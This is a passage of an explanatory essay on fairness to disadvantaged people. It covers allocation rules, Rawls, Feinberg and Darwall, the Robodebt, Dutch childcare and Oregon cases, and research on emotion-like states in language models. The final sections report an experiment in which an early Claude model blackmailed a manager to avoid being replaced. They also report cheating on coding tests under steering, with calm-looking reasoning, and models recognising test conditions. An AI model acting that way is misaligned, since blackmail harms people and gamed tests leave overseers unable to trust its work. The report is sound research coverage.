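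Maximising the sum of the logarithms of welfare is the same as maximising the product of the two welfares. This is similar to Nash's rule, but it ignores the 40 units that Ana could secure for herself. Doubling Ana's welfare doubles the product whatever the split, so the 2 in her formula doesn't affect which split is chosen. Ben therefore neither loses nor gains units for being disabled.

The last objective in the table, maximin, does give Ben extra, but it can be very demanding. If Ben got only a tenth as much as Ana from the same number of units, maximin would give him 99 of the 100 and leave her with 1.

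An optimiser can't work out which of these objectives is right by studying Ana and Ben more closely. The designers could keep the sum and still reach the other two results by changing the weights. If each point of Ben's welfare counts double, the best split is 50 and 50, and if it counts four times, he gets 80. Some philosophers and economists defend utilitarianism by building such weights into the measurement of welfare, so that a person's "utility" already reflects how much their gains matter morally. Someone still has to choose the weights in this version, which Sen remarks is uncontroversial "mainly because it says so little".

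### Choosing without knowing who you are

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to choose principles of justice that doesn't rely on anyone's kindness. In his thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, free and equal people have to agree on these principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which keeps them from knowing their own characteristics and place in society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also assumes that they are mutually disinterested, meaning that each wants to do well and takes no interest in how the others do.

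If Ana knew who she was, she could look after herself and ignore Ben. Behind the veil, she may turn out to be Ben, so she has to protect his interests to protect her own. Rawls concluded that ignorance and mutual disinterest together achieve the same purpose as benevolence. He thought they also gave clearer guidance, because someone who loves both Ana and Ben still has to decide what to do when their interests conflict.

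Reasoning from ignorance suits an optimiser because it takes no feeling, but it doesn't settle how many units Ben gets. If the optimiser assumes an equal chance of being either person and maximises its expected welfare, it will choose the split with the largest total, which leaves Ben with 20. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism in this way. If the optimiser instead makes the worst outcome as good as possible, it will give Ben 80. Sen finds it "very unclear" what people behind the veil would choose.

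Rawls argued for something like the cautious choice, but he measured advantage in primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than welfare. If we count only units, a split of 50 each is best for the worse-off person. Ben then gets the same as Ana, although he can do less with it.

Someone also has to put the optimiser behind the veil of ignorance. If its objective is to get as much as possible for Ana, it gains nothing by pretending not to know who she is. Rawls was addressing people who already wanted to live on fair terms with one another. His argument suggests that such people can work out what is fair without benevolence, but it doesn't explain why a person or a machine should want fair terms.

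### Learning what is fair from the majority

Designers who don't want to choose the weights themselves could ask the public. Suppose nine people in ten belong to Ana's group and say that Ben should get 10 units, while the remaining tenth belong to his group and say 60. An optimiser that aims to agree with as many people as possible gives him 10, and one that averages the answers gives him 15. Following public opinion in this way would have meant endorsing slavery in many societies, particularly if the survey had excluded the slaves.

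In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021), the psychologist Ben Kenward and the philosopher Thomas Sinclair think that machines built in this way could hold back moral progress. They start from the difficulty of finding values that everyone shares. Human rights come close, but they don't determine how a system that allocates scarce medicine should weigh patients with different diseases. Designers therefore tend to copy the values of their users, who trust a system more when its judgments match their own.

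People who rely on such a system may then stop questioning it, as pilots sometimes rely too much on an autopilot. Kenward and Sinclair compare the result to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants continued to apply to employers and employees. They also note that moral progress has usually come from minorities who won over the majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice. These methods can only partly influence decisions that people have handed over to a machine. For example, the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* would have had no effect on a system fitted to the previous year's opinions.

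Refitting the system every year would help only if people kept forming their own opinions. If they came to see 10 units as the normal share for someone like Ben because the system always produced that figure, next year's survey would partly measure the system's influence.

The obvious alternative is to give the machine better values than most people have. Kenward and Sinclair object that a small group of engineers would then choose everyone's morality, with less democratic legitimacy than a system that at least tries to follow public opinion. They also expect people to resent the machine. People often dislike those who seem morally superior and discount the views of outsiders, and a machine that preached at them could seem to be both. This is a guess based on how people treat other people, and Kenward and Sinclair say they know of no research that tests it on machines. The objection about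 legitimacy is stronger, but the procedure with the most democratic legitimacy gives Ben only 10 units.

Future generations might be at a greater disadvantage than people alive today. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a fear that C. S. Lewis described in *The Abolition of Man*, that one generation might gain the power to determine the values of all later ones. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI could put some people alive today in roughly that position. Even if they decided by a worldwide vote, the voters would be a tiny group compared with the people who had to live with the result.

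### Could an AI without our values treat people better?

If copying people's values is this risky, an AI that didn't share them might be an improvement. The economist Scott Sumner argued in 2025 that an AI built by Nazis would treat Jews better if it failed to adopt its makers' values than if it succeeded. His argument draws on Rorty's idea that moral truths depend on history and society.

Sumner is right that indifference can be better than hatred. An optimiser aligned with people who want Ben to suffer will hurt him on purpose, whereas a paperclip maximiser will not. But the paperclip maximiser will take his 100 units, and everyone else's, as soon as it has a use for them. An unaligned AI would need some concern for Ben to have *better* ethics, and it is unclear where that concern would come from.

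Sumner answers that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply posted that June, divides this into two claims. It rates the first, that the most powerful future agents will cooperate with one another, as more than 90% likely. It treats the second, that they will include humans in their cooperation, as much less certain. Most people know something about how farms treat chickens, yet the price of better treatment seems to influence them more than any moral insight. The post therefore suggests that growing wealth has probably helped animals a little and that growing intelligence probably has not. It also warns that we measure moral progress by today's standards, so past changes would look like improvements even if some were only fashions.

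The remark about chickens is only an impression, but it shows the weak point in Sumner's view. An AI trained on Nazi values could reason its way to better ones only if those values contained something to reason from, such as a principle of fairness that its makers applied to Germans but refused to apply to Jews. If the bad values were more consistent, the AI would have no such inconsistency to correct.

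Sumner also can't easily rely on Rorty for support. Rorty denied that the Greeks were irrational to hold slaves, so he wouldn't have expected greater intelligence to make them stop. An optimiser of the kind Yudkowsky describes could model a slave's life in complete detail without being moved by it.

### What does Ben's complaint do?

An optimiser can treat a complaint as evidence about welfare, and this can leave the person who complains worse off. Suppose the optimiser maximises the sum of welfare and at first gives Ana and Ben 50 units each because it assumes they are alike. Ben complains that his disability makes everything harder and that he gets only half as much welfare as Ana from the same number of units. The optimiser believes him and cuts his share to 20. If it had aimed to help whoever was worse off, the same complaint would have raised his share to 80, which would also give him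 a reason to exaggerate.

Some complaints give an optimiser no new information about welfare. Ben might say, "I know that Ana gets more out of these units than I do, and it's still unfair to give her most of them." The sum-maximiser's calculation already includes the first part, and the second part doesn't bear on its objective, so the complaint doesn't change the allocation. Complaints can also understate disadvantage. People who have had little all their lives may have learned to want little, and an optimiser that relied on complaints would overestimate their welfare.

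A bargaining optimiser would treat a complaint as a forecast of resistance. If Ben is angry enough to burn the barn, Ana's expected share falls from 70 to 60, so she would give up to 10 units to remove the threat. She could offer Ben a better deal, hire a guard, or persuade him that his share is fair. If a guard costs 3 units and the other options cost more, she would hire the guard, and Ben would be watched but have no larger share than before.

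In both cases the optimiser could manage without Ben's complaint. It could learn as much about his welfare from a good enough medical examination, and as much about his plans from a good enough spy. Treating the complaint only as information leaves out that Ben is *claiming* something, as a person who is entitled to it.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained what difference that makes in "The Nature and Value of Rights" (1970) by imagining Nowheresville, a place whose inhabitants are as kind as we like but have no rights. Someone treated badly there may be unhappy, but it doesn't occur to him to demand better treatment as his due. Feinberg thought self-respect depends on being able to make such claims. If an optimiser in Nowheresville gave Ben 80 units, he would have good reason to be pleased, but he would have no right to complain if it later gave him less.

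Stephen Darwall develops a related idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. If you get him to sympathise with you, so that he wants your pain to stop, he has the same sort of reason to move his foot that any bystander has to help. If you instead demand that he move it, you give him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand and to hold him responsible if he ignores it.

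A claim differs from a benefit in that its holder can waive it. If Ben has a right to 50 units and lets Ana keep some of them, she does him no wrong by keeping them, but his permission doesn't change how much good those units would do him.

### Can a demand have authority over something that feels nothing?

It seems possible to specify much of this authority without mentioning feelings. A cloakroom attendant has to give a coat to whoever presents the right ticket, even if he dislikes them or thinks someone else is colder. Designers could treat Ben's claim the same way by forbidding the optimiser to leave him with less than 50 units unless he agrees, however much the total would rise. If he complained, it would have to stop, give its reasons, and make up for any shortfall. His claim would limit what the optimiser may do, rather than being one more quantity for it to weigh.

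These rules would protect even Hume's weak creatures, because Ben's claim would count whether or not he could burn anything down. But the designers would have to write them carefully. An optimiser told only to minimise complaints might frighten Ben into silence or make the complaint form impossible to fill in, if that were easiest. The rules would therefore need to protect his ability to complain as well as his 50 units.

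Deciding which claims are valid is harder. The planters also made demands and thought they had the authority to do so, which was a problem for the idea that solidarity means deferring to the disadvantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of theories, associated with Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, in which moral principles must be justifiable to each person they affect. An optimiser could search for a division that neither Ana nor Ben could reasonably reject. But Ana might reject 50 units each because she benefits more from the units, and Ben might reject it because he needs more of them to live equally well. The designers need a view about fairness to decide which objection is reasonable, just as they did to choose the weights.

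A list of valid claims would also miss complaints that nobody had foreseen, like that of the mother whose family was sleeping in a car. The optimiser could pass these on to a panel with the power to change the rules. The definition of a claim doesn't require the panel's members to have feelings. But if they are human, sympathy and anger will probably influence which new complaints they take seriously, as they did in the campaign against the slave trade. This is another way an agent without feelings might depend on the feelings of others, as the collective claim suggests.

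Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Darwall thinks that people normally hold one another responsible through resentment and indignation, and that someone who feels guilty is accepting the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nicholas Southwood with an objection to Gauthier that rests on a similar thought. If people are moral only out of self-interest, someone who cheats Ben has no reason to feel guilty about him, and at most a reason to be annoyed with herself for acting irrationally.

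An optimiser that broke its rule about Ben's 50 units would feel neither guilt nor annoyance. It could still admit the breach to him, explain it, return the missing units and change whatever had caused the mistake. If taking responsibility means doing these things, a functional emotion could replace guilt, or the optimiser might not need even a functional emotion. Someone who thinks that accepting blame has to hurt will say that the optimiser has only followed a procedure. Ben gets his units back either way, and he can still complain to the optimiser's designers, who can feel guilt.

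## How have real decision systems without feelings treated the disadvantaged?

The designers of a system without feelings can feel guilty when it harms someone, but they can also defend it. Australian officials defended an automated debt system for almost three years after newspapers showed that many of its debts were wrong. Governments have mostly used much simpler systems than the optimiser that divided food and medicine between Ana and Ben, but the records of these systems still show what can happen to poor and sick people when a formula decides what they get or owe.

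### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. A computer compared the earnings people had declared to the welfare department with the figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often a whole year. But the law bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight, so they get help when they need it.

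Suppose Ben earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year. He then stops work to study and claims a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, he loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar he earns above 100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben's actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
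| His averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None claimed | 500 |
| Benefit based on the average | None claimed | 50 |

Ben declared his income correctly and received the right amount. But the average makes it look as if he was overpaid 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and owes 5,850 dollars. A 10% penalty brings the total to 6,435 dollars.

Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had also worked for half a year and then studied. Few people on benefits earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the department's data for a public inquiry, writes in Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of people who earned money while on youth payments had stable incomes, and that 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments did.

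The former judge Catherine Holmes led the inquiry, a Royal Commission, and her overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week. It used "behavioural insights" to design the letters, and left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. The department took recipients' perspective to save money, but Holmes found no sign that anyone had used the same insights to predict how poor people would react to a sudden demand for thousands of dollars.

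Over the next two months, the media reported many wrong debts and, in one case, a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the critics. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals cancelled some debts because an average doesn't prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it in draft.

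Two court cases ended the practice. During Amato's case, the government's chief legal adviser concluded that averages alone could not prove a debt, and in November 2019 the government stopped relying on them. It later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled another 1.75 billion in debts. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the national anti-corruption commission found that two senior officials had acted corruptly by misleading others about the scheme, but it did not refer them for prosecution.

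The government had expected a package made up mostly of Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years. Instead, the scheme has cost it more than 2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). An optimiser designed only to protect the budget would therefore have rejected Robodebt if it had predicted the lawsuits, but that would have protected recipients only because they could sue.

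Besides Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully suspended people's benefit payments. In October 2026 it invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for the suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 families as fraudsters over childcare benefits. *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) describes how small mistakes led to enormous debts. By law, parents who had been overpaid had to return the whole benefit. For example, if a mother received 10,000 euros for childcare but forgot to report a small pay rise that would have reduced her benefit by 200 euros, she had to repay all 10,000. One mother's debts reached 92,000 euros. Some parents got into trouble over a missing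 signature.

Algorithms helped choose whom to investigate, and for at least two and a half years one of them used applicants' nationality. More than half of the affected families had immigrant backgrounds. But people, not algorithms, decided that a mistake over 200 euros should cost 10,000. Parliament passed the law, officials read it strictly, and judges agreed with them for years. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the courts had applied the law more ruthlessly than it required.

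In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised it to compensate a group of parents, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court changed its reading of the law in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In Australia, the welfare department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might conflict with the law. Sympathy may have made some of these lawyers look harder, but they could find the problem by comparing officials' actions with the law.

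### Oregon's list and the rule of rescue

In 1990 the US state of Oregon ranked medical treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state wanted to insure more poor people by paying for fewer treatments, so it planned to fund treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out. Unlike the Australian and Dutch systems, this one was open to inspection. *The Oregon Plan*, a paper written before the plan became law, describes it as an attempt to ration health care openly and take account of the community's values.

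The first list ranked treatments by their cost per healthy year gained. Suppose a dental cap costs 40 dollars and makes someone's life 10% better for four years. That is worth 0.4 of a year in full health, so the cap costs 100 dollars per healthy year. An ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can kill the woman. If surgery costs 4,000 dollars and gives her 40 more healthy years, it also costs 100 dollars per healthy year. The two treatments tie, and a 38-dollar cap would rank higher than the surgery. The arithmetic is correct, since 100 caps at 40 dollars each cost as much as one operation and produce the same 40 healthy years.

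The real list ranked dental caps for exposed tooth pulp about as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy and appendicitis. The commission in charge found this absurd and stopped ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness alone. It grouped them into categories, with treatments that prevent death and restore full health near the top, and moved some individual treatments by hand. Some experts blamed the first list on poor data. The physician David Hadorn thought the method itself was at fault because it ignored the "rule of rescue", the strong feeling that we must save someone who is about to die if we can.

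The commission's reaction could have been a bias, but not the identifiable-victim effect, because the commission was ranking treatments and had no particular patients in mind. The reaction can also be justified without appealing to feelings. The woman could lose her life, while each of the 100 dental patients would lose at most some comfort. Cost-effectiveness analysis adds their small losses together until they equal hers, but no single person suffers the total. Someone who thinks the largest individual loss should count for more can put the surgery first without feeling anything, and designers could build that priority into a system's objective. The reaction therefore looks like a correction, because it drew attention to something the formula had left out.

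The same feeling can bias decisions when rescue and prevention compete for money. By 1987 Oregon had stopped paying for many organ transplants, partly to fund care for pregnant women. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died that year while his family was trying to raise money for a transplant, and many people demanded that the state restore the funding. But care during pregnancy also saves children, though nobody can say in advance which ones. If it saves more of them for the same money, more children die when the state gives priority to rescue.

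The rule of rescue also did not correct another fault in Oregon's method, which used a survey of how people rated life with various symptoms and disabilities. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan because such ratings could lead the state to value disabled people's lives less, much as the optimiser that maximised total welfare gave Ben fewer units. The government based its objection on a law against discrimination, not on an urge to save anyone in immediate danger. Oregon changed its method and got approval in 1993.

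### An AI that won votes by helping poorer players

A system without feelings can also treat disadvantaged people better than human decision-makers do. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where everyone received 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

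Suppose Ana has 10 coins and puts in 5, while Ben and two others have 2 each and put in both. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. The AI's rule competed against three standard ones, which would divide the fund as follows:

| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

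Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI then tested rules on these simulated players and learned which ones won the most votes. Its final rule was closest to the third in the table, since it rewarded players for giving a large fraction of what they had. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

New groups of people played under two rules and voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by fraction. At the highest level of inequality, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction, which was not reliably different from a tie.

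The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In a version where the poorer players had 4 coins each, 63.3% of voters preferred the AI's rule to the human referees. The referees had ordinary emotions and a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment, yet they rewarded poorer players too little for giving a large share of the few coins they had.

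The AI helped the poorer players because they outnumbered rich players three to one and helping them won votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. The rich player had some protection because they could withhold their coins. When the researchers trained another AI on simulated players who only maximised their own returns, it paid nearly everything to the poorer three. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. Someone with neither votes nor coins to withhold would have had no such protection. A player who needed most of her coins for food would have got almost nothing under the winning rule.

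Overall, 57.2% of players preferred the rule trained on human behaviour to the one trained on self-interested simulations, though the two did about equally well when everyone started with the same wealth. This lends some support to the collective claim, that a society's norms depend on its members' feelings, because the AI had no feelings itself but learned from people who probably resented free riders.

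### Would more feeling have prevented the scandals?

People with ordinary emotions designed Robodebt and the system behind the Dutch scandal, defended them and heard the appeals. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that decisions about poor people need someone who can feel sorry for them. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2021) writes that bureaucracies staffed by humans "can be cold and sterile" too. Some emotions may have made matters worse. In 2015 Scott Morrison, the Australian minister who approved Robodebt's development, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Anger at cheats made such a promise popular, although welfare fraud was tiny according to the evidence before Holmes.

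Different rules could have protected Ben without changing anyone's feelings. If the department had been required to prove his debt, it would have asked his employer for payslips and seen that he earned nothing after December. If its objective had been to pay people the right amount rather than to save money, it would have had little reason to use averages. And if it had been required to apply the tribunal's rulings to similar cases, the first few appeals could have ended the scheme.

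Sympathy without such rules achieved much less. The department's officers had instructions to send people who contacted them to the website, however sorry they felt for them. Public sympathy in early 2017 did not stop the scheme either. It may have encouraged the journalists, campaigners and lawyers who kept challenging the scheme, but some of them may have acted out of respect for the law instead.

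Having a person check a computer's decisions is not enough to prevent wrongful accusations. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS looked for fraud in unemployment claims. Ranchordás reports that its accusations were wrong 93% of the time when fully automated and 44% of the time when an employee took part. The error rate remained high with employees because they often trusted the software. The lower rate may not even be due to the employees, who may have handled clearer cases.

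Ranchordás argues that governments need more empathy as they automate, by which she means perspective-taking and explicitly not more emotion. She says officials should find out how people who are ill, poor or unused to computers will cope with a service before automating it. Afterwards, they should forgive honest mistakes, give people in difficulty more time and sometimes take on the burden of proving suspicions raised by the software. France passed a law of this kind in 2018 that gives people a right to make a mistake the first time.

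She also says that only human decision-makers can choose to be empathic. But many of her proposals are rules, and software could forgive Ben's first mistake as reliably as an official could. It might even be fairer, since officials may empathise only with people like themselves, a concern she mentions. In one of her own examples, automation helps parents of newborns in Estonia, who don't have to apply for benefits. The government offers them what they are entitled to and they only have to confirm it, so they have no long form to fill in and fewer chances to make a mistake.

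Software that follows fixed rules is less suited to unforeseen hardship, so Ranchordás wants officials to judge exceptional circumstances case by case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, which include plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear way to have them reviewed, and algorithms that independent experts can inspect. It also recommends more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and consultation with frontline staff, who may be the first to hear a complaint that the rules don't cover.

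## Do today's AI models have anything that works like moral emotion?

Nothing in Robodebt's software resembled an emotion. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are a less clear case because they learn from human writing. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of fiction, news and conversations. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model predicts text better if it keeps track of people's emotions.

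Later training, or post-training, teaches the model to answer as a particular character, a helpful assistant. Developers can't specify how it should act in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares this to method acting, in which an actor's beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

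### Finding emotion concepts inside Claude

This comparison is based on *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model reads each word, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which influence what it writes next. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that represented particular emotions, whatever the text was about.

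The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "guilty", "compassionate" and "indignant". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so a story about guilt had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought. They then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from each of these averages, and removed patterns that also occurred in emotionally neutral text.

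Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) in stories about guilt and (3, 2) in all the stories. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), the guilt "vector", which is a direction in which activations can move. A new text with activations of (6, 2) lies further in that direction than one with (3, 2), so the guilt vector is more active in it. The real model has far more activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

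Several checks suggested that the vectors track meaning and not just emotional words. In one, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers raised only the dose, from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Similar emotions also had similar vectors, and the main difference among the vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this correlation surprising, since much simpler language software might show it too.

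Some vectors were active in situations where a decent person might feel a moral emotion. The "loving" vector became more active as Claude prepared to answer people in trouble. The "angry" vector was active while Claude considered a request to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. This looks like indignation on behalf of other people, the emotion that might lead Carla to punish Ana. But the researchers chose this example from the transcripts in which the "angry" vector was most active, and it doesn't show that the vector's activity made Claude refuse.

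### What happens when researchers change the activations

To test whether a vector has any effect, researchers can "steer" the model by adding some of the vector to its activations as it runs. In the example with two activations, adding the guilt vector to (3, 2) gives (5, 2), the average for a story about guilt. Subtracting the vector steers the model away from guilt.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether steering changed Claude's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between every pair from a list of 64 activities, then turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Ratings tended to be high for activities that activated the "blissful" vector and low for those that activated the "hostile" vector.

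The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Claude would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

So the vectors help determine what Claude chooses, at least on a questionnaire, but they don't fully explain its preference against fraud. Before post-training, the model had largely the same preferences and similar emotion activations, but its preference against harmful tasks was weaker. Some of that preference must therefore come from post-training.

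Steering also affected serious misconduct. In one test, the model acts as an email assistant at an invented company. It learns that another AI is about to replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of trials. Steering it towards desperation by 5% of the usual size of its activations raised the rate to 72%. Steering it away from desperation by the same amount, or towards calm, reduced the rate to zero. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test, partly because it often recognises that it is being tested.

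In another experiment, the model had to write programs to pass tests, but could pass them only by cheating. It cheated in about 5% of trials when the researchers steered it strongly away from desperation, and in about 70% when they steered it strongly towards desperation.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current text, so while Claude writes a story they follow the character's feelings. The same vectors represent the user's emotions and Claude's. The researchers trained a separate detector to find emotions that a speaker had but wasn't expressing. It worked on dialogues like its training data, but in ordinary documents it mostly picked out passages with little emotion.

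A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude may instead reproduce an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant again. This difference matters for guilt, which leads people to make amends partly because it lasts until they do.

### Do models punish unfairness out of anger?

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested fairness, which the Anthropic study did not. They gave Carla's role in the third-party punishment game to 1,159 people and to 4,068 AI agents running on four language models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent got a written profile based on one of the human participants, including that person's score for sensitivity to injustice.

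In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. An observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. Before and after deciding, observers reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how strongly, on scales from −100 to 100.

All four models reported more negative feelings about unfair splits than people did, and punished more often. GPT-3.5 was the only model that also reported negative feelings about fair splits. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models reacted to a split of 16 and 14 almost as they did to one of 20 and 10, and the cost influenced them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

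In three of the models, reported feelings also predicted punishment better than they did in people. For unfair splits, the correlation between how pleasant observers rated their feelings and how often they punished was −0.19 for people, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini.

Liu and colleagues compared observers who had to report their feelings with observers who did not. Asking for a report made people punish more. It had about the same effect on o3-mini and a larger effect on the other three models. The researchers conclude that the models use something like emotion to decide.

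A simpler explanation is that a language model continues the text in front of it. Once it has reported a feeling of −80, that number is part of the text, and in human writing people who say they are outraged tend to do something about it. Asking about feelings also suggests that they should matter. Liu and colleagues checked for such effects in people by having some of them solve a maths problem on the same grid instead of reporting an emotion. These people punished less. The researchers did not run this comparison on the models, so a different question might have affected the models just as much. A model that imitated people who report anger and then punish would produce the same result, although Liu and colleagues say the experiment shows the models do not merely reproduce patterns from their training text.

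The models' all-or-nothing response also looks more like a rule than anger. Anger usually grows with the offence, and so does the penalty for inequality in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. A model that had learned to punish unequal splits would treat 16–14 and 20–10 alike. Liu and colleagues mention this possibility.

The models' weak response to the price of punishing is less informative, because they lost nothing real. People didn't lose much either, though, since 9 points were worth about one US cent.

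### Do newer models respond to emotion differently?

The models in *Outraged AI* date from January 2024 to May 2025, so they are old by the field's standards. Experiments in 2026 tested newer models on related questions, but not in the same punishment game.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tests how adding an emotion to the description of an act changes seven models' ratings of its acceptability, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, a description of buying a dog from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter included the words "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy." Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by more than a point in one small model. In a second set of cases, about what people deserve, the added emotion led models to rate an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one up to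 20% of the time.

The larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed their ratings less. People showed no systematic change, which fits the failed attempts to use disgust to make people's verdicts harsher. But some of the models' reactions make moral sense. Remorse led them to rate acts as *more* acceptable, perhaps because someone who feels remorse has recognised a fault.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats. After each of 20 rounds, the model saw a picture of its partner's face. Older models cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners whose expressions suggested goodwill and 43.6% with partners who looked pleased to have exploited them. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied more on their partner's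 reputation and past choices, and facial expressions influenced them only under some conditions.

Newer and larger models therefore seem harder to sway with emotional cues. But both experiments concern emotions that models read about or see in someone else, so they don't show whether models have anything like emotions of their own.

Models can also behave fairly without mentioning emotion. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models and people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to what game theory recommends. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models tended to cooperate in two economic games, and their written reasoning was largely about fairness. This resembles how the unfeeling official decides, but written reasoning can omit part of what caused a decision. When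 Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it sometimes cheated while its reasoning still read as calm and methodical.

### A functional emotion or a description of one?

A novelist can describe rage without being angry. To show that a model has a functional emotion, we need evidence that one of its internal states affects its behaviour as the emotion would, and that the model isn't just predicting what an angry character would do.

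Claude's calm cheating is good evidence of the first kind. Nobody had told the model that it was desperate, and it wrote nothing desperate, so its own words can't explain the increase in cheating. That is a big advantage over asking a model to report its feelings. Developers can also train models in how to describe their feelings. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its own welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them.

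In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) call the two possibilities "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking". They compared the two in Qwen3, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. When they told the model to be afraid, it reasoned about how a frightened person would choose and refused every gamble. When they steered its activations towards fear, it became more cautious but still took better odds into account, as frightened people do.

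Steering the model towards sadness or disgust also made it refuse more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, as those emotions do in people. Steering it towards anger, however, made it give more to welfare claimants, whereas angry people give less than others do. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger vector may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage.

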